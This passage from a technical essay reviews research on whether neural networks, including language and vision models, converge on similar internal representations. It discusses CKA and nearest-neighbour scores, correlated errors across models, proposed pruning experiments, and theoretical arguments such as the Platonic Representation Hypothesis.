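That last result suggests that the memorising networks were more scattered but also had something in common. Suppose the generalising and memorising networks have variances *V*₁ and *V*₂ around their own centres, and the centres are δ apart. The average squared distance is 2*V*₁ between two generalising networks, 2*V*₂ between two memorising ones, and *V*₁ + *V*₂ + δ² between one of each. If the memorising networks had only scattered more widely around the same centre, δ would be zero and they would be closer to the generalising networks than to each other. The last two distances are equal only if δ² = *V*₂ − *V*₁, so the centre must have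 moved too. This is only a rough guide, because canonical correlation distances don't behave exactly like distances in space. But a common shift would make sense, because the five networks had all learned the same wrong labels.

The networks' answers are better evidence that they failed in different ways. On the training images, the final outputs were nearly identical within each group. On new images, the generalising networks still agreed, but the memorising networks did not, even though they had learned the same labels for the same pictures. This was almost bound to happen, since random labels contain no rule for classifying a new picture. Morcos and colleagues also expected the generalising networks to be more alike, because fewer solutions also work on new images.

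To test similarity scores, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, trained similar groups of five networks on labels that were correct, partly random or entirely random. A good score should be higher for two networks from the same group than for two from different groups. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on photographs, CKA and three scores based on nearest neighbours separated the groups perfectly. By those scores, even the networks trained on random labels were more like each other than like any network from another group. The canonical correlation score that Morcos and colleagues had used separated the groups less well, at 0.81 out of 1, which may be why their study found memorising networks no closer to each other than to generalising ones.

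Like PERMANOVA, this test looks for differences between groups, so it doesn't show whether the networks trained on random labels were more scattered. Klabunde and colleagues have released the networks, so other researchers could measure the spread within each group.

Small networks better fit the claim that weak networks fail in different ways. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard width to seven times it. Narrower networks were less accurate and resembled one another less. The correlation of accuracy with the distance between networks was −0.96. The researchers compared the same number of neurons from every network, so comparing more neurons can't explain why the wide networks looked more alike. But accuracy rose with width, so having few neurons could have made the networks both less accurate and less alike, without either causing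 the other.

In another experiment, they trained 200 networks of the same design on the same images, but with different random starts and learning rates. The learning rate sets how large each correction to the weights is. The networks fell into five clusters that matched their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All 200 fitted the training images about equally well, and many were similarly accurate on new ones. Successful networks can therefore differ even when they share a design and training data.

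There is less evidence about networks whose training is stopped too early. Morcos and colleagues followed language networks through training and found that the early layers settled before the later ones. But they compared each network with its own final state, not with other half-trained networks.

### Untrained language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), Usama and Chang report that untrained language models have more similar representations than trained ones. They gave 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each problem, they recorded the model's representation at the end of the prompt. They compared randomly initialised versions of the models in the same way. Across the 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones.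 They conclude that models start out similar and training makes them diverge, the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies.

Chance could account for much of the 0.864, because Usama and Chang used the standard form of CKA, which rises with width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score of random data. For 800 problems, the formula gives 0.84 with 4,096 numbers per problem, a common width for models of this size, and 0.72 with 2,048. Random data could therefore score nearly as high as the untrained models and higher than the trained ones. If the untrained models' numbers are less correlated than the trained models', the two averages also have different chance levels and can't be compared directly.

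Researchers can correct for this by leaving out each input's comparison with itself. Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings to break the match with the pictures, standard CKA barely changed, but the corrected version fell to zero. Usama and Chang knew about the problem and say that centring the data and using a second score reduce it. Standard CKA already includes centring and is still inflated, but the second score is more useful.

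That score, the mutual nearest-neighbour score with five neighbours per problem, was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones. Chance alone would give about 0.006. Two models that agreed only on which of the four tests each problem came from would score about 5/199, or 0.025. Chance inflation may therefore explain much of the CKA figure, but it can't explain why the untrained models shared so many neighbours.

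A more likely explanation is that random weights preserve some of the structure of the input. Two prompts that share many words, or are about the same length, may stay close together in any untrained network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, shows that similarities between inputs can make networks look spuriously alike, and proposes removing the effect of those similarities before comparing the networks. Wang and colleagues also found some similarity between two untrained image networks, which they attributed to drawing all the weights from the same distribution.

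*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) examines a finding that an untrained network matched brain scans of the visual cortex better than a trained one did, and traces it to how the data were normalised. Without the usual normalisation, the comparison depended mostly on the strength of the response to each image, especially for the untrained network. A similarly crude property could make untrained language models look alike, which is another reason for caution in interpreting their similarity.

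The trained models' average also combines layers with very different CKA values. Usama and Chang identified the first layer in each model from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.875 before that layer, slightly above the untrained models' 0.864, and 0.274 after it. Training may therefore make models diverge mainly in the layers that prepare an answer.

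Even a low CKA doesn't prove that two networks have little in common. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce CKA to about √(*k*/*N*) or lower, where *k* is the number of dimensions the original representation uses and *N* is the number of inputs. With eight dimensions and 800 inputs, √(*k*/*N*) is 0.1.

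Untrained vision models have little in common with trained ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described how each of 162 models arranged 22,248 pictures of objects, using 50 dimensions per model. A dimension might group pictures of animals or pictures of one colour. They measured how often each dimension recurred in the other models. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum, but a low score on this measure doesn't show that untrained networks differ from one another. Among trained models, performance didn't explain which had more widely shared dimensions, so the weaker ones weren't noticeably more distinctive. This fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that each weak model is weak in its own way.

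### Representations of problems that models fail

Usama and Chang also measured how similar trained models' representations were on hard and easy problems. The same 14 models attempted every problem, so this tests failed attempts rather than failing networks. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The nearest-neighbour measure was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Because the two sets of problems are similar in size, chance inflation would produce a CKA gap of only about 0.01.

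The models' representations were more similar to each other on problems that most of the models failed. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which reduces the differences between the models. Similarity was clearly higher on hard problems than on easy ones for science and misconceptions, but the difference was negligible for common sense. In mathematics, similarity was lower on hard problems (a CKA of 0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

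Their explanation for the exception resembles the Anna Karenina principle. Few methods give the right answer in arithmetic, so successful models have to work in similar ways, whereas several lines of reasoning can lead to a correct answer about science. They proposed this after seeing the results, but it can be tested, because it implies that formal logic should behave like mathematics.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

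Two networks can represent inputs differently and still give the same answers, so their mistakes are more direct evidence of how they fail than their representations are. If each weak network is weak in its own way, weak networks should get different questions wrong, or give different wrong answers to the same question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

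Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. On the smaller leaderboard, their statistical model implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 52% of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and to about 74% if each is one standard deviation above. On the larger leaderboard, the corresponding figures are 39% and 45%.

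Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The design resembles that of Huh and colleagues, but leaving out models from the same developer removes one source of shared training.

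More accurate models agree more often simply because both are right more often. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. On questions with ten options, two models that are each right half the time should agree on about 28% of answers by chance. If they agree on 40%, their similarity is 0.17. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on about 81%, so if they agree on 85%, their similarity is 0.21. The full measure also takes account of the probability that each model gives to every option. On both of the benchmarks that Goel and colleagues used, similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

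These results support the comparison in Tolstoy's line, since strong models make similar mistakes and weak models' mistakes are less alike. But weak models still choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, so their failures are far from entirely individual.

It is less clear that weak models differ because each fails "in its own way". If two models have learned nothing relevant to a question, their answers may be almost random, and they will often disagree even though they fail for the same reason. Goel and colleagues' measure gives two models a similarity of zero if both assign a probability of 10% to each of ten options, even though their outputs are identical. Noisy brain scans pose a similar problem, for which Finn and colleagues recommended showing people the same film twice. Asking a model the same question in several wordings would help to show whether its mistakes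 are consistent.

The strong models' agreement could also be partly an artefact of errors in the answer key. When a question's official answer is wrong, all the models that give the right one appear to make the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's, because the strong model makes fewer errors overall.

Similar mistakes are not the same as numerous shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the proportion of false claims that two models both accept is

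*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models are wrong on 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, they share errors on about 8% of claims. If both are wrong on only 5%, they share errors on about 2.6% even with a correlation of 0.5. Improvement can therefore make mistakes more alike while making shared ones rarer.

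Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with simple classifiers that use a model's internal representation to predict whether a claim is true. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families, so the errors were still correlated, though less strongly, when the models came from different developers.

Language models share some of their errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 got the same 16 questions (3.3%) wrong. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models had predicted that all of them would fail on only 0.11%. The gap remained when only one model per company was included. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different companies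 had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a result that contradicts the claim that weak models fail in their own ways. It measured how far models' responses deviated from what they should have been on 62 tasks. The weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. The high correlation is harder to dismiss than the low one, which comes from a single pair and is therefore weak evidence that strong models differ.

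### Disturbed hosts and networks that never worked

The microbiome hypothesis concerns what happens when a disturbance makes an animal, such as a coral or a chimpanzee, lose control of a microbial community it had regulated. Most network studies instead compare networks that work with networks that never did. An untrained network is more like an animal that microbes haven't yet colonised than like a sick one.

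If damaged systems vary more than they did before the damage, the damage has made them diverge. But if networks that never worked vary more than successful ones, training may have made the successful ones more alike without anything making the others diverge. Diamond's domestication example is closer to the network case, because zebras were never domesticated.

Networks are also often less independent of one another than hosts are. People in a microbiome study have their own genes, diets and medical histories, even if they share a household or a hospital. Networks often share training data, design and code, and some start from the same pretrained weights. This can make networks alike for reasons unrelated to whether they succeed or fail. The five memorising networks, for instance, shared a set of random labels.

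On the other hand, researchers have far more control over networks than over hosts. Unlike microbiome researchers, they can make hundreds of copies that differ only in their random initialization, keep an undamaged version of each, and apply exactly the same damage to all of them.

### A matching test

A network experiment that matched the biology would begin with perhaps 40 networks that share a design, training data and learning rate but have different random starts. Researchers would measure how alike the networks are, damage each one, and measure again with the same inputs. They could damage the networks by pruning them (removing some of their weights, usually the smallest), adding random noise to the weights, or training them further on corrupted labels.

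The average squared distances would separate scatter from a common shift, using the same reasoning as for the memorising networks. Here are some imaginary results:

| Effect of the damage | Two intact networks | Two damaged networks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks scatter | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Networks move together | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Networks scatter and move together | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Each network should be compared with damaged and intact versions of the other networks. Comparing it with its own earlier state will make the distances in the last column too small.

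Damaging each network with different random noise would make even identical networks differ, so a rise in dispersion would be weak evidence that they fail in different ways. Removing the smallest weights, or retraining every network on the same corrupted labels, is a fairer test because the same rule applies to all of them. If researchers use random noise, they should damage several copies of each network separately. If copies of the same network fail alike but different networks fail differently, the differences come from the networks rather than the noise.

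The effect of damage also depends on its severity. A network that has lost all its weights gives the same output for every input, so extreme damage must eventually make networks alike again. Testing several levels of damage would show whether dispersion rises first, and would help distinguish the three models of stress that Zaneveld and colleagues described.

Damage can change how correlated a network's activations are, and therefore the CKA similarity score expected by chance. Using a corrected CKA or a nearest-neighbour score would avoid mistaking this for a real change in similarity. Also, 40 networks make 780 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they share networks. Ma's microbiome tests did not account for this kind of dependence.

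Researchers could also run the test with the pairwise model from brain research. They would damage the networks by different amounts, so that their accuracy ranged from good to poor, and then compare pairs of badly damaged networks to see whether the nearest-neighbours model or the Anna Karenina model fits better.

Nobody appears to have run the whole test, but several experiments cover parts of it. The largest is *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller* (2022), which trained 1,320 networks to control simulated insect flight, using the same data but different random starting weights, and then pruned them in stages. About two-thirds of the networks (858) could lose 93% of their weights before their error passed a set limit, and only five could lose 95%. The networks therefore tolerated similar amounts of damage, but the study measured only the size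 of their errors, not whether different networks made the same errors.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) comes closer to that question. It trained five networks to detect attacks on internet-connected devices, pruned each one, and recorded which types of traffic it became worse at recognising. The pruned networks had only about 12% of their surviving weights in common. A type counted as damaged only if at least three of the five networks had become much worse at recognising it. This rule is useful for finding reliable effects of pruning, but it hides the individual failures that the Anna Karenina principle predicts. Suppose there are ten types and each network loses two. If all five networks lose the same two, two types count as damaged. If each loses a random two, only about 0.6 types count on average, even though every network is just as badly damaged.

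*Lost in Pruning* (2021) found that, across a range of pruning levels, pruned networks still behaved enough like the network they came from that it could be distinguished from separately trained networks. Some of the variation among pruned networks at those levels must therefore have existed before the damage, so a test needs measurements from both before and after.

The networks that Klabunde and colleagues released may be the quickest way to start. For their language experiments, they took 25 versions of BERT, a language model, that other researchers had pretrained from different random starts, and trained them further, some on correct labels and some on random ones. Unlike the image networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on random labels from the beginning, these had already learned something useful before the training on random labels began. Comparing the spread of each group before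 and after the extra training would need no new networks, although groups of five could reveal only a large difference.

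## Why capable networks might converge, and rival explanations

Similarity scores can show that two networks group inputs alike, but not why. Huh and colleagues argue that networks should become more alike as they improve because harder training leaves fewer possible solutions, larger networks get closer to the best one, and training favours simple solutions. A rival explanation is that networks are alike mainly because they have similar training data, designs and designers.

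### More tasks leave fewer solutions

Every training example and every task rules out some networks. A network that can do ten tasks can also do any five of them, so the networks that can do all ten can't outnumber those that can do the five. Huh and colleagues conclude that fewer representations are adequate when networks are trained on more data and more tasks. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They regard predicting the next word of a text as a varied set of tasks, since it may require knowledge of grammar in one sentence and geography in the next.

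Cao and Yamins had already made this argument to explain why networks trained on difficult tasks come to resemble brains. They called it the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

Requiring a network to do more tasks leaves fewer solutions, almost by definition. But this applies most directly to networks that have to do the same tasks. Vision and language networks do different tasks, so shrinking the set of solutions for each doesn't by itself bring the two sets closer together. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common, and they restrict the argument to networks that perform well on many tasks.

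Having few solutions also doesn't make them similar. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how nervous systems control movement, raises this objection to the contravariance principle.

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) examines recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward from each step. Networks with identical settings gave the same outputs in training but produced them in qualitatively different ways, which fell into only a handful of types.

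### Larger networks and simpler solutions

The argument from size assumes that one representation is best for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to produce it, so two small networks can settle on different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and therefore to each other, because two networks that are each within a distance *r* of the same point can't be more than 2*r* apart.

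The argument's weak point is its assumption that only one representation is best. If two equally good representations are 10 units apart, and one network is within 1 unit of the first while another is within 1 unit of the second, the networks are at least 8 units apart. Making the networks larger would bring each closer to the representation it is already near, without bringing the two together.

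A larger network also has more ways to compute the same answers, so a network with a billion weights could learn a needlessly complicated representation of its own. Huh and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simplicity prevents this. Engineers create some of this bias deliberately, by penalising large weights or switching off random neurons during training. But networks also seem to tend towards simple solutions without such measures, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

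*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* shows that this bias may hide other workable solutions. For each task, the researchers trained a series of networks and penalised each new one if a weighted sum of an earlier network's activity could predict its own. The new networks still learned the tasks, but they arranged their inputs differently and kept track of information in different ways. Some also did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions absent from their training.

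These results support the idea that ordinary training keeps finding similar solutions even when others exist. They also suggest that the similarity depends on the training method as well as the task. Because an unusual solution is sometimes better, selecting networks for performance won't always favour the common one.

### The same answers from different representations

Even if a task allowed only one correct set of answers, networks could represent the inputs differently. Suppose a layer with two neurons places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The first input is 1 unit from the second and 0.5 from the third, so the third is its nearest neighbour.

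Stretching the second coordinate tenfold moves the third input to (0, 5). Dividing the next layer's weights for that coordinate by ten keeps that layer's totals the same, so the network still gives the same answer to every input. But the first input is now 5 units from the third, and its nearest neighbour is the second. CKA between the original layer and the stretched one is only about 0.49.

The factor doesn't have to be ten, so any network with such a layer has countless equivalents that differ in their geometry. Making the task harder doesn't rule any of them out, because they all do equally well on every task. Something else has to explain why two trained networks would end up with the same stretch.

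### Small weights and noisy weights

One candidate explanation is the size of the weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied linear networks, in which each neuron passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. The networks learned to list the properties of items. In one example, the items were a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the properties included being able to fly and having petals.

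When such a network has finished learning, the weights of its two layers are

*W*₁ = *Q*√*S* *V*ᵀ and *W*₂ = *U*√*S* *Q*⁻¹.

The training data determine *U*, *S* and *V*, but *Q* can be any invertible transformation. Multiplying the two layers together cancels *Q*, so *Q* doesn't affect the answers. In the stretching example, *Q* leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by ten.

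Saxe and colleagues showed that if training starts from small random weights, *Q* ends up close to a rotation or reflection, which changes what individual neurons do but preserves all distances. In two networks they trained from small weights, individual neurons responded differently, but the networks' tables of similarities between items were nearly identical. In two networks trained from large weights, the tables differed even though the networks gave the same answers. Two networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights must have identical tables.

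In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution available to a two-layer linear network, whether or not training would find it. They then asked which useful properties would force the solutions to have the same geometry.

Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to input noise forces networks to form the same representations. Resistance to input noise selects networks whose overall function from input to output is as small as possible, but the layer in between can still arrange the inputs almost arbitrarily. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the representations formed the shape of an elephant. This freedom is a problem for the argument from simplicity, because a preference for simple functions would still let the representations differ.

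Resistance to noise in the weights does fix the geometry. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error depends on the sum of the squared activity in the middle layer and the squared weights leading out of it. Suppose that the network in the stretching example simply has to output the two original coordinates:

| Stretch of the second coordinate | Squared activity | Squared outgoing weights | Total |
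|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 26 | 1.01 | 27.01 |

A large stretch raises the activity, and a large squeeze raises the outgoing weights. The total is lowest at a stretch of about 1.41, where the first input's nearest neighbour is again the third. All networks that resist this noise as well as possible therefore have the same distances between inputs, although their representations may be rotated relative to one another.

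Two networks can both be pushed towards economy and still learn different representations, depending on which quantities are kept small. Keeping the weights of both layers small generally gives a different geometry from keeping the activity and outgoing weights small. The two geometries coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They adjusted the network until its combined activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its label for any image in the training set. In a separate test, they altered networks in ways that left their answers unchanged, such as rescaling neurons or adding useless ones. Noise in the weights then damaged the altered networks more than the originals.

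Small weights also seem to matter in recurrent networks. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compared networks with small and large output weights. On a task of producing a repeating cycle, three networks with small output weights had very similar activity apart from rotations, while three with large ones differed visibly from one another. The size of this contrast varied between tasks.

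These results make the argument from simplicity more precise by requiring small weights and activity within the network, not just a simple overall function. Many engineers penalise large weights, so this could be a real cause of similarity. But to explain why similarity rises with ability, more capable networks would also have to be closer to solutions with small weights and activity. Neither Saxe and colleagues nor Braun and colleagues show that they are.

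### What identical predictions guarantee

Identifiability theorems describe how much of a network's internal representation is determined by its predictions. Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of models that learn to predict labels or other targets, the predictions determine the representation up to a linear transformation. The result strictly applies only with unlimited data and computing power, but in their experiments with ordinary amounts of both, representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other as the networks and data sets grew.

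A linear transformation can stretch one direction tenfold, though, which can change which inputs are nearest neighbours. Two networks could therefore satisfy the theorem, and a stitching layer could join them perfectly, even if the same input had different nearest neighbours in each. The theorem better supports the idea that capable networks hold the same information than the idea that they arrange it in the same way.

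Real networks also never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions may guarantee much less similarity between their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) includes a proof about two models that assign the highest probability to the same label for each input. As a quantity ρ in both models grows, each puts almost all the probability on that label and the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their representations of the inputs can remain different. Two very accurate classifiers are much like these models, since both put nearly all the probability on the right label.

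In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove stronger results by using the nonlinear step that linear networks lack. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero has a kink in its response where its input crosses zero, and a linear transformation can't remove it. So if two networks match up to a linear transformation both before and after a layer of such neurons, their kinks must be in the same places. The individual neurons that matter to the task must then match too, apart from their order and scale.

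The guarantee depends on how hard the task is. If a layer has *d* neurons, and any network of that design needs at least *m* neurons whose kinks affect the result to do the task, then at least *m*/*d* of the neurons must match. In a layer of 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match if the task needs at least 80 such neurons, but only 10% if it needs at least 10.

Another of their theorems assumes a match between the networks only at the last of the layers compared. If the earlier layers contain no redundant neurons, individual neurons must match in every earlier layer. There are exceptions, but weights chosen at random have zero probability of producing one.

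Both conditions may fail in real networks. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could favour the exceptions, though Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think it does. Redundancy is a more obvious concern, since most of the insect-flight networks mentioned earlier could lose 93% of their weights. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the share of a layer's neurons that the task needs is what matters, not the number of weights. They expect this share to be moderate or high in many networks, but they haven't measured it.

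An experiment by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks gives the theory some support. When tasks were harder, networks trained from different random starting weights developed more similar activity, even though their final weights differed more. The theory predicts this because redundant or reordered neurons can make weights differ without changing the computation.

Matching neurons still don't guarantee high similarity scores. If one network has a single copy of a neuron and another has 100, the 100 copies add 100 times as much to the squared distances between inputs, which has the same effect as multiplying the single neuron's activity by ten. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks with matching sets of neurons can therefore have very different CKA scores if they hold different numbers of copies.

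Their theorems compare networks that solve the same task, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also covers networks that solve different tasks in the same world. Yamins and Nayebi say this broader claim still rests mostly on experiments.

### A common target for pictures and text

Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why networks trained on different kinds of data might converge. They imagine the world as a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Some events tend to occur close together in time.

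A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Suppose it does this by multiplying its representations of the two observations entry by entry and adding up the products, as in CKA. The total should be high for pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures exactly this:

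PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))].

Here *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are how often each observation occurs, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often they occur as a pair. If a dog and a lead each make up 10% of observations, chance alone would make them 1% of pairs. If they actually make up 4%, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A learner that does its task perfectly has representations that satisfy

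*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*,

where the dot stands for the sum of products and *c* is the same for every pair.

To connect pictures with text, Huh and colleagues assume that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that each identifies the event. Two pictures then occur together as often as the events behind them, and so do the corresponding sentences. The PMI values are therefore the same for pictures, sentences and events, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences should arrive at the same table of values, or kernel, apart from the constant.

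This argument also deals with the stretching problem, at least for the final layer of such a learner, because the training objective applies directly to the sums of products and no later layer can undo a stretch. But earlier layers could still be stretched, and most networks aren't trained this way.

The assumption that observations preserve all information is much stronger than it may seem. Suppose red apples, green apples and autumn leaves each make up 10% of events. Leaves appear with red apples in 4% of pairs and with green apples in 0.5%. In pictures, the PMI with leaves is 1.39 for red apples and −0.69 for green ones. If a writer calls both kinds "apple", the word makes up 20% of observations and its pairs with leaves make up 4.5% of all pairs, which gives a PMI of 0.81. A learner trained on the text gets only this one value for both kinds of apple, and more training on the same text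 would not recover the difference.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text can carry different information. A sentence can't fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in free speech. They suggest that a weaker version of the hypothesis could hold, in which agreement rises only up to a limit set by the information the two kinds of data share. That fits the earlier finding that more detailed captions bring language models closer to vision models. But this version is harder to test, because low agreement could mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the data share little information.

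"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests its theory with colours, which suit it because a colour word corresponds fairly closely to something visible. The paper compares a representation built from how often colours occur together in small photographs with others taken from language models. Both kinds arrange the colours in roughly the way people perceive them. This shows that pictures and text can lead to a similar arrangement, but few subjects translate between the two as easily as colour.

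Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise two further problems. The PMI values may differ between data sets, because a collection of holiday photographs and a news archive don't pair things equally often. A representation with at most 4,096 numbers would also have to capture the PMI values of billions of items, which is possible only if the table of these values has a much simpler structure than its size suggests. Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.

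They add that some contrastive networks, including CLIP, learn how strongly to scale the sums of products, which changes the best solution. It is also unclear why PMI should matter to networks that aren't contrastive learners, such as ordinary language models. The derivation is therefore best seen as proof that convergence is possible in an idealised world, not as an explanation of the similarities researchers have measured.

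### Shared attributes, data and habits

Bangachev and colleagues propose instead that networks represent an object roughly as a sum of its attributes, such as "animal" and "furry", and that different networks share the same list of attributes. Each network gives the attributes its own weights and directions, and adds some error. Objects that share many attributes should then be close together in any good network, even if the exact distances vary.

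This would explain why networks agree more about neighbours than about distances. It doesn't fully solve the stretching problem, though. The proof assumes that no network gives any one of an object's attributes far more weight than the others, and a tenfold stretch could break that assumption.

To test the idea, they took 30 representations from 24 models of pictures, text or both. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each representation as a few active features from a list of 16,384. The nearest-neighbour score was usually higher for these features than for the original representations, especially between pictures and text. The method also discarded features that were active for more than 10% of items, which may have contributed to the higher scores. In another test, subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the results made every pair of models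 more alike.

These findings suggest that part of the difference between networks is superficial. They don't settle whether what networks have in common comes from the world or from the way people build and train them. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers also favour designs that run well on the available computer chips.

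Bangachev and colleagues looked for the influence of such factors across all 435 pairs of their 30 representations. They used a statistical model to predict each pair's similarity from properties such as size, depth, release date, type of data and amount of training data. Similarity rose with the amount of training data used for whichever model in the pair had less. It was also higher when both models were recent or when both handled text, and lower when one handled text and the other pictures.

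One explanation is that more data makes models alike by reducing random error. A test on common English words supports this. Language models and other text models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones, and the shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency. A word four times as common would have about half the shortfall, which is how errors usually shrink as a sample grows. The pattern also held among nouns, verbs or adjectives alone, and among words that every model treats as a single unit.

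But models trained on more of the internet probably also share more of their training pages, and the 435 comparisons can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of shared data. Recent models also tend to have similar designs and training methods. Many of the properties in the statistical model are correlated with each other, and each representation appears in 29 pairs, so the results show what correlates with similarity more reliably than what causes it.

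Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks trained on separate sets of photographs, so networks don't need the same training images to be compatible. Huh and colleagues also cite Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. But both results come from stitching, which can join networks that rely on different features.

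Shared data alone doesn't make networks alike, since the ImageNet models that Wu and colleagues compared still fell into groups by design and training method. Bangachev and colleagues cite a finding by Ciernik and colleagues that networks with similar training objectives have more similar representations.

The similarity between vision and language models is harder to attribute to shared training data, since one learns from pictures and the other from text. But people tend to photograph and write about the same things. A model trained on pictures taken in random places might be much less similar to a model trained on text about human concerns. If the world itself drives convergence, rather than people's choice of subjects, networks trained on records of the world that people didn't select in the same way should still become more alike as they improve.

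### Whether matching networks represent the same thing

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if two networks arranged every input identically, this wouldn't show what either network represents. Philosophers usually expect a representation to be about something in particular, not just to encode an input, and a theory of representation has to explain how a representation can be mistaken.

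The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed why causes alone don't determine what a representation is about. A pattern of brain activity might occur when someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. We would normally say that the pattern means "dog" and that the horse causes an error. But if the pattern means whatever causes it, it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and it is never wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

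Similarity scores have the same problem. One vision network might place pictures of boats together because of their hulls, and another because of the water around them. If nearly all the pictures show boats on water, the two arrangements could be almost identical. In a real example, Smith and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where shape and colour can lead to the same groups. Researchers can separate some possibilities by adding new inputs, such as boats on trailers, but they can't test every alternative this way.

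Landau and Keren mainly dispute the claim that networks are recovering the structure of reality. They accept that the hypothesis has a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. The mathematical argument about PMI needs only this modest reading, so their objection does not affect it.

They also describe the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of Fodor's problem. This is less convincing, because the correction removes similarity that arises by chance between two networks, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if the similarity were perfect and not due to chance.

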